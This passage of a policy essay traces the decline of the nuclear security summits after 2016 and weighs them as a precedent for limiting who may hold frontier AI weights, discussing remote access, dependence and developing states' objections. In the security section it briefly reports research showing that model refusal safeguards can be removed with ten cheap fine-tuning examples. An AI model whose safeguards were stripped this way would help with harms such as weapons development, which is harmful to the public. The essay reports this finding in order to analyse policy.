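In autumn 2014 Russia announced that it would not take part in preparing the 2016 summit. Loukianova reports that its stated reason was "doubts regarding the added value" of the meeting. All 53 participants in the Hague summit were invited to the 2016 summit, and only Russia declined.

Russia's stated reason only partly resembles the non-aligned charge that the summits did work that belonged to the IAEA. Russia had attended three summits, so it could not complain of exclusion. In Vienna in 2016 it argued for a narrower IAEA role in nuclear security, whereas a government that thought the agency should take over the summits' work would want a broader one.

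Loukianova thinks the crisis over Ukraine is a better explanation, and the timing supports this. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Washington cut off cooperation on nuclear energy that year, before the long-running joint work on nuclear security officially ended in December. Moscow seemed to be linking the two kinds of cooperation.

This break did practical damage. The United States and the Soviet Union had supplied research reactors and HEU fuel to much of the world, so removing the fuel from a Soviet-built reactor usually meant sending it to Russia, as Ukraine had done. By 2025, according to Holgate, American and Russian disagreements had also blocked progress in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including on how exporters could encourage their customers to maintain good security. Disputes among the Security Council's permanent members had hampered the experts who support Resolution 1540.

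### Did leaders lose interest?

Interest was already slipping before the summits ended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported in 2014 that the Obama administration's latest budget request cut core threat reduction and non-proliferation programmes by nearly 18%, including the programme that removed HEU and converted reactors. The request also pushed back the target date for converting or closing 200 reactors. Since the administration that founded the summits proposed these cuts in the year of the Hague summit, resentment in Havana or Tehran is an unlikely cause of the decline.

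The summits had partly made up for this with deadlines. Cann and colleagues explain that governments hurried to keep their promises before the next meeting because they did not want to look weak on security in front of other leaders. Cann and colleagues warned in March 2016 that this pressure would disappear.

The suspicion did hold nuclear security back after 2016, and many of the sponsors then turned to other issues. Holgate reports that one summit host has said outright that its focus on nuclear security is over. The Global Partnership has shifted its focus to chemical and biological threats. The IAEA carried out three peer reviews of physical protection in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. Covid-19 had halted such visits for a time, which hurt nuclear security everywhere, regardless of anyone's view of the summits.

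The Lowy Institute's *Ten years after nuclear security summits, what now* (2026) suggests that attention to nuclear security is hard to keep because the only visible result of good security is an absence of incidents, so a minister who funds it has nothing to show. The summits solved this for a few years by giving leaders an audience when they shipped uranium or opened a training centre.

### How much did consensus matter?

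The IAEA's conferences work by consensus, which helps explain why their declarations were so general. The 2013 declaration contained no specific commitments and did not mention the work of other groups. Roth attributes this to politics within the agency and contrasts it with the hundreds of specific actions that came out of the summits.

But governments at the summits used gift baskets to get around the same rule, and IAEA members can make joint statements too. According to Holgate, the 2024 conference produced two new joint statements, which became information circulars. Willing governments could have announced twenty, so the rule cannot explain why so few came forward.

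Roth even sees an advantage in the failure to reach consensus in 2024, because it let the presidents use stronger language, such as a warning that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities may compromise security. He thinks governments should stop treating an agreed declaration as the measure of success.

The suspicion mattered more because of the consensus rule, which still gives a small number of critics considerable power. In Vienna, a few states could hold up a sentence about the summits every September, and in 2024 one state stopped a declaration.

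### Where the suspicion did matter

Most of the decline happened because leaders stopped paying attention and Washington and Moscow broke with each other. These explanations fit the evidence that states holding nuclear material regressed, the Contact Group lost its leadership and fewer ministers came to Vienna. The exclusion explanation fits the arguments over wording and, less certainly, the shortage of outside signatures.

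Suspicion probably did more harm through its effect on funding. The Group of 77's insistence on voluntary funding for the IAEA's security work left that work vulnerable when donors lost interest. Holgate reports that the Nuclear Security Fund's resources and number of donors are shrinking, and that the agency is struggling to offer all the training it planned at its new centre outside Vienna. Donors caused the shortage, but a larger share of the regular budget would have reduced its effect.

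At the 2024 conference, Grossi tried to answer the fear that security would hold back peaceful uses. The IAEA's *Securing our Future* (2024) quotes him calling nuclear security "not a hindrance to technology access" but "an enabler".

### From 2025 to the next conference

The work now takes place mostly in Vienna and mostly among officials. The IAEA (2025) intended to submit its 2026–2029 security plan to its Board in September 2025. The Lowy Institute sees the revision of the agency's four main guidance documents and the reviews of the amended physical protection convention as the main opportunities for progress. Holgate considers the new version of the physical protection recommendations an important test because members could weaken or strengthen the guidance.

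At the IAEA Board's meeting in March 2026, Japan strongly supported the agency's central role and called for every state to join the physical protection convention (Shimizu, 2026, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). NTI planned a new edition of its index for 2026.

Holgate advises supporters of the convention to prepare for its next review conference, possibly in 2027, by drafting a declaration early and finding allies who will resist attempts to weaken it.

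The next ministerial conference on nuclear security is due in 2028. The 76 states that backed the 2024 statement asked the IAEA to keep holding one every four years. They also urged all members to send ministers, although most of the 76 had not sent one themselves.

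## How far does the episode apply to limits on holding frontier AI?

The summit leaders asked governments to guard, convert or give up nuclear material that already had an owner. Governments and researchers are now discussing international rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), also citing security. The strictest possible rule would determine who may possess the most capable models.

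### What a limit on holding would mean

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses "frontier AI" for models that may pose serious risks to national security and are the largest yet trained, measured mainly by computing power.

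A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", or keep them and sell remote access. A remote user sends a question to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, but never has a copy of the model.

Under a limit on holding, only organisations that met a security standard could possess the weights of the strongest models. The standard might use the five levels of protection defined by RAND, an American research institute. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top levels are meant to withstand attacks by governments. A limit set at the third level would therefore have barred every developer at the time from holding the strongest models, even those it had trained itself.

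### Current proposals

The proposals in two international texts from autumn 2026 fall well short of a limit on holding frontier AI. Finland and Norway launched the first, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in September. In it, leaders asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

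In November a smaller group of governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control. They acknowledged that people can remove a model's safeguards, but wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

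Belfield's plan goes further and would have each government require companies to report large training runs in advance, show how they protect their weights, and share safety test results. Regulators might eventually decide which models a company could release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that countries applied these rules, and would also promote research and shared benefits. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then bar countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced AI chips.

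Belfield chose chips because they are physical and few companies make them. Each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Even this plan mainly limits who can train frontier models. It restricts holding them only indirectly, because a country without these chips could still download any weights that a developer published.

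### The security case

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and block the user, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, for example, a biological weapon, but these safeguards are easy to remove. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise them.

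One leak could supply everybody with a model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies, so the number of holders matters a great deal. If each holder has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with five holders and about 87% with 100.

Timing is also a problem. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when a thief could already steal it. A government that waited for proof of danger might act too late.

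Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can move the risk elsewhere. People who cannot get a model legally may turn to smugglers, unmonitored services or foreign providers with looser rules. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips. The ten-example attack also worked through a company's remote service, because the company let customers retrain its model.

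These are good reasons to doubt that a limit would work perfectly, but weaker reasons to abandon it. Most people who switch to an unapproved chatbot are not planning an attack, so a limit could drive away many harmless users and still reduce the danger if it kept the strongest models from a few dangerous people.

### What scholars compare AI with

Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but they have mainly drawn on parts of nuclear history other than the Nuclear Security Summits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Those works draw on the IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The review does not discuss the summits.

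*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also does not include the summits among its five case studies, which are the IAEA, the START treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. The comparison between the summits and a limit on holding AI is therefore original, and no body of research has tested it.

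One group of scholars in Hatz's review gives a warning close to the non-aligned complaint, that controls run by a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality. The nuclear system faces the same criticism. Another study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Hatz defends comparing nuclear and AI policy even where the technologies differ, because it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This reasoning reasonably applies to the summits, which differ from a limit on AI in several important ways.

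### Is there an agency to bypass?

No AI agency has the IAEA's staff, inspectors or decades of guidance, so there is no equivalent body to take work away from. But the United Nations now has a forum on AI open to all states, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

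Developing states have already said that they expect others to use the UN. At the Geneva meeting, the Group of 77 (2026) and China called it the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. Two months earlier, the Group of 77 (2026) and China had called any approach that sidelined multilateral processes unacceptable.

The organisers of a smaller meeting on AI would have a better excuse than the summits' hosts had, because the Global Dialogue is mainly a forum for exchanging views and has no power to inspect. But they would also have more power than the summit participants, who could only try to steer the IAEA, an agency whose Statute other governments had helped to write. The founders of an AI agency would decide who votes, who pays and what inspectors may see.

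Such choices can last a long time, as they have at the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on its Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the General Conference elects the other 22. A similar formula for AI could give today's leaders a permanent advantage. Belfield suggests that the new agency could grow out of cooperation among allies, through their AI safety institutes and a series of AI summits. This route would probably be faster than starting at the UN, but it is also the most likely to revive the complaint about steering.

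The signatories of the September call seem to have anticipated this complaint. They proposed an institution to UN member states and asked them to build on existing international mechanisms.

### Would the leading states and companies limit themselves?

The summits left most of the world's bomb material off the agenda, whereas frontier AI rules start with the strongest models. Belfield expects regulation to focus on five to ten very large companies. The Paris Declaration's promise to build shutdown mechanisms covers models in training and internal use, so a company could not escape it by keeping its best model private.

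The leaders of two of these companies have also spoken in favour of oversight. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for governments to evaluate and verify what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). No nuclear-armed state made a similar offer about its warheads at the summits.

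The two states that matter most, the United States and China, have accepted much less. At the same meeting the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, measured by the performance of large clusters of chips. Neither country signed the September call at its launch, and neither is on the published lists for the Paris Declaration.

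The United States pressed other governments to act at the nuclear summits, but supporters of an AI agreement may have to persuade the United States itself. They would also lack the legal argument that Egypt and South Africa could make under the NPT, because no treaty commits the owners of frontier AI to give anything up in return for others' restraint.

Another gap is that neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration mentions models that armed forces hold. If companies had to meet strict rules while defence ministries were exempt, developing states could repeat Brazil's objection about military stocks almost word for word.

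Accepting tests is also different from accepting a limit on possession. The same security standard would apply to everyone but burden them unequally. A company that passed would pay for better protection but keep its models, while everyone who failed would lose the right to have one.

### A converted reactor and a remote model

The difference is clearest in what the user still has afterward. Suppose a university in a developing country runs a research reactor on HEU and agrees to convert it. The university gives up its HEU and receives low-enriched fuel. The engineers may have to adapt their experiments, but the reactor stays in the same building and they still decide how to use it.

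The university depends on a fuel supplier, as South Africa did when the United States threatened to withhold fuel. But with a year's supply in store, it can keep running for about a year after a dispute while it looks for another seller. The supplier also learns nothing about the university's experiments just from selling it fuel.

The same country's health ministry might want an AI model to summarise patients' records in a local language. If the ministry had the model's weights and suitable computers, it could keep the records in its own building, train the model further on local examples and use the same version for years.

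If a limit denied the ministry the weights, it would have to send each record to a foreign provider, either whole or with the private details removed. The provider could raise the price, retire the model, refuse some kinds of request or obey a government order to cut the country off. If access ended, the ministry would have no stock to use, so its service could stop the same day.

Remote access therefore provides the benefit only while the provider cooperates, whereas the owner of a converted reactor keeps both the benefit and control. Conversion works because it separates the useful part of the technology from the dangerous part. A developer cannot yet do this reliably with model weights, because anyone who has them can undo the safeguards. The nearest equivalent of low-enriched fuel would be a model too weak to be dangerous but still useful for the ministry's work.

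Remote access has advantages, especially for poor countries. According to 2024 figures that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs. A ministry without those processors could not run the strongest model even if it had the weights. Remote services are also getting cheaper, and the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

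Gomes replies that cheap access replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on a platform. This seems right, and the market is concentrated. Third World Network, which publishes research on behalf of developing countries, cites a RAND estimate that American models received about 93% of visits to the main AI chatbot sites in August 2025. Web visits are a rough measure because they leave out models people run on their own machines.

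Some arrangements could reduce this dependence. A provider could keep the weights in a guarded data centre inside the customer's country, or several providers could promise in a treaty not to cut off hospitals. The ministry would then have a stronger claim to the service, but it still would not own the model.

The charge that controls hinder peaceful use is much stronger against a limit on holding frontier AI than it was against the summits, because the limit would deny most states the model weights by design. Supporters of the limit would have to show that remote access to the models was a fair substitute.

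### Copies, companies and downloads

When Ukraine shipped out its HEU, other governments could be fairly confident that it was gone. A government that returned an AI model's weights could keep a perfect copy on a hard drive. A thief could also copy the weights and leave the original in place. The summits' most visible achievement, removing material from whole countries, therefore has no good equivalent in AI.

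Hatz reports that some scholars see the release of trained weights as a risk that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. This makes prevention more important, which supports an early limit. But it also makes compliance harder to prove, so suspicious governments would have less reason to trust one another.

Private companies train and hold many of the strongest models, so they have to be part of any agreement. This can help when a government stays out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not. But a company that sells remote access to its models could profit from a rule that stopped customers from having the weights. Such a rule would make it easier to believe the old non-aligned fear that security was a pretext for protecting an industry.

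The signatories had more mixed interests than that suggests. One was Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models for download and had more than two million of them by 2025, according to Gomes.

Many capable models are already in circulation. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model that rivalled leading closed systems when it appeared in January 2025. No agreement can recover every copy of such a model, so a limit would apply only to later models. A club of Western states also could not easily deny AI to an excluded country if Chinese developers kept publishing their weights.

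The availability of good downloadable models weakens both the developing states' complaint and the security case for a limit. A ministry that could download a good model would lose less from a limit on the best ones, but such a limit would also hinder a terrorist less. The limit would be worth the resentment only if the newest models were much more dangerous than those already available, and if their developers could protect them long enough to prepare defences.

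The threshold would also have to rise over time. Belfield uses a training run of 10^26 calculations as the current trigger for closer scrutiny and expects governments to raise it. If they did not, a model that was exceptional one year could stay restricted long after it had become ordinary. Gomes raises the opposite concern, that thresholds based on computing power miss smaller models that people can modify and run on their own machines.

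### Who writes the rules, and could they harden?

The Paris Declaration shows how quickly such a text can change. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and says others may still join. The Dutch version, published a day later, names nine governments and nine companies, and no longer lists the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

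Companies did not sign the nuclear summit communiqués, but they were present in Paris, and this changes the argument about who makes the rules. Developers know things about their models that governments do not, so excluding them would be foolish. But it is awkward for a company to help write the standard that decides whether its competitors may hold a model, especially if most of the world's governments are not involved.

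A promise about AI could become a requirement in much the same way as the 2014 pledge on nuclear security guidance. The Paris signatories committed to complying with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Once a country made a standard law, AI companies would have to follow it to do business there. Large companies might then apply it everywhere, including in countries that had never discussed it.

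Belfield's chip agreement would become binding much faster, because a government that did not adopt certified AI rules would lose its right to import advanced chips. Belfield sees this penalty as an incentive to take part, but a country that had no say in the rules would see it as leverage.

Developing states do not necessarily want AI rules to be voluntary. In May 2026 the Group of 77 and China said that voluntary approaches alone could not address systemic risks, in a passage mainly about bias, surveillance and manipulation. The Group is much more cautious about nuclear security, where it wants funding for the IAEA's work in that area to remain voluntary. It may be more willing to accept firm rules on AI because it expects them to bind companies in rich countries.

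### What developing states have said

Fewer governments supported the recent AI texts than attended the first nuclear summit, and a smaller share of the supporters belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement.

| Text or meeting | States | Non-aligned members | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear summit, April 2010 | 47 | 17 (36%) | Both |
| Call for Control, at its launch in September 2026 | 20 | 5 (25%) | Neither |
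| Paris Declaration, Canadian list, November 2026 | 6 | 1 (17%) | Neither |
| Paris Declaration, Dutch list, November 2026 | 9 | 2 (22%) | Neither |

The five members behind the September call were Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By 25 September, 26 countries had supported it, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Bahrain also signed the Paris Declaration, and Sierra Leone is on the later list.

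Any government could endorse either text, so a missing name does not mean that a government was excluded, whereas at the nuclear summits it often did. South Africa supported the September call even though it had refused to sign the 2014 nuclear pledge. The call may have been easier to accept because its signatories promised to avoid widening the gap in access to AI. It also required little of South Africa, which has no leading frontier developer.

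*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from meetings in New York. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Barbados wanted every state to be able to help shape the rules.

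Pakistan's position on AI resembles the one it took on nuclear technology in Seoul, but this time it is asking for a limit that would also restrain the leaders in AI. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that it also backed a China-led initiative on AI cooperation.

Other governments were less worried about the danger than about becoming dependent. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users" of technology from elsewhere, or simply receive rules they had little part in making (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries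 could also come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

Developing countries do not all agree, however. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance, while South Africa and Kenya signed a call for mandatory testing. None of these statements directly addressed a limit on holding weights. The Group of 77 came closest in May, when it asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other systems on, among other things. Remote access might satisfy that request, but the Group went further in July, saying that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape the technology.

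China has its own reasons to encourage these complaints, since American export controls are aimed largely at it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese report with a co-leader from Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the UN. It argues, with some merit, that "technology control" has failed to stop AI from spreading and leaves less room for cooperation.

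Indifference probably kept many countries from joining the nuclear pledges. It is less likely to keep them out of a dispute over AI, because almost every country has hospitals, schools and businesses that could use it. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022.

### Is there a closer precedent?

The summits are the best match for the existing AI texts. The September call and the Paris Declaration are also voluntary statements that some leaders made outside any treaty, about a danger they thought concerned everyone. Their organisers let any government sign, which avoided one of the summits' mistakes.

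Export controls are a closer precedent for limits on holding frontier AI, because they also keep technology from those who do not meet the supplier's conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks buyers to protect the nuclear material they import, so security can be a condition of possession. Belfield presents the chip agreement as an extension of existing export controls. But model weights do not have to be shipped like reactors or chips, and a developer can publish them to the whole world at once.

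Resolution 1540 fits less well because it targets non-state actors, and the companies that train most frontier models are themselves non-state actors. A similar resolution on AI would have to specify which companies could keep their models. The United States could also veto it, having told the Council in September that it rejected international controls.
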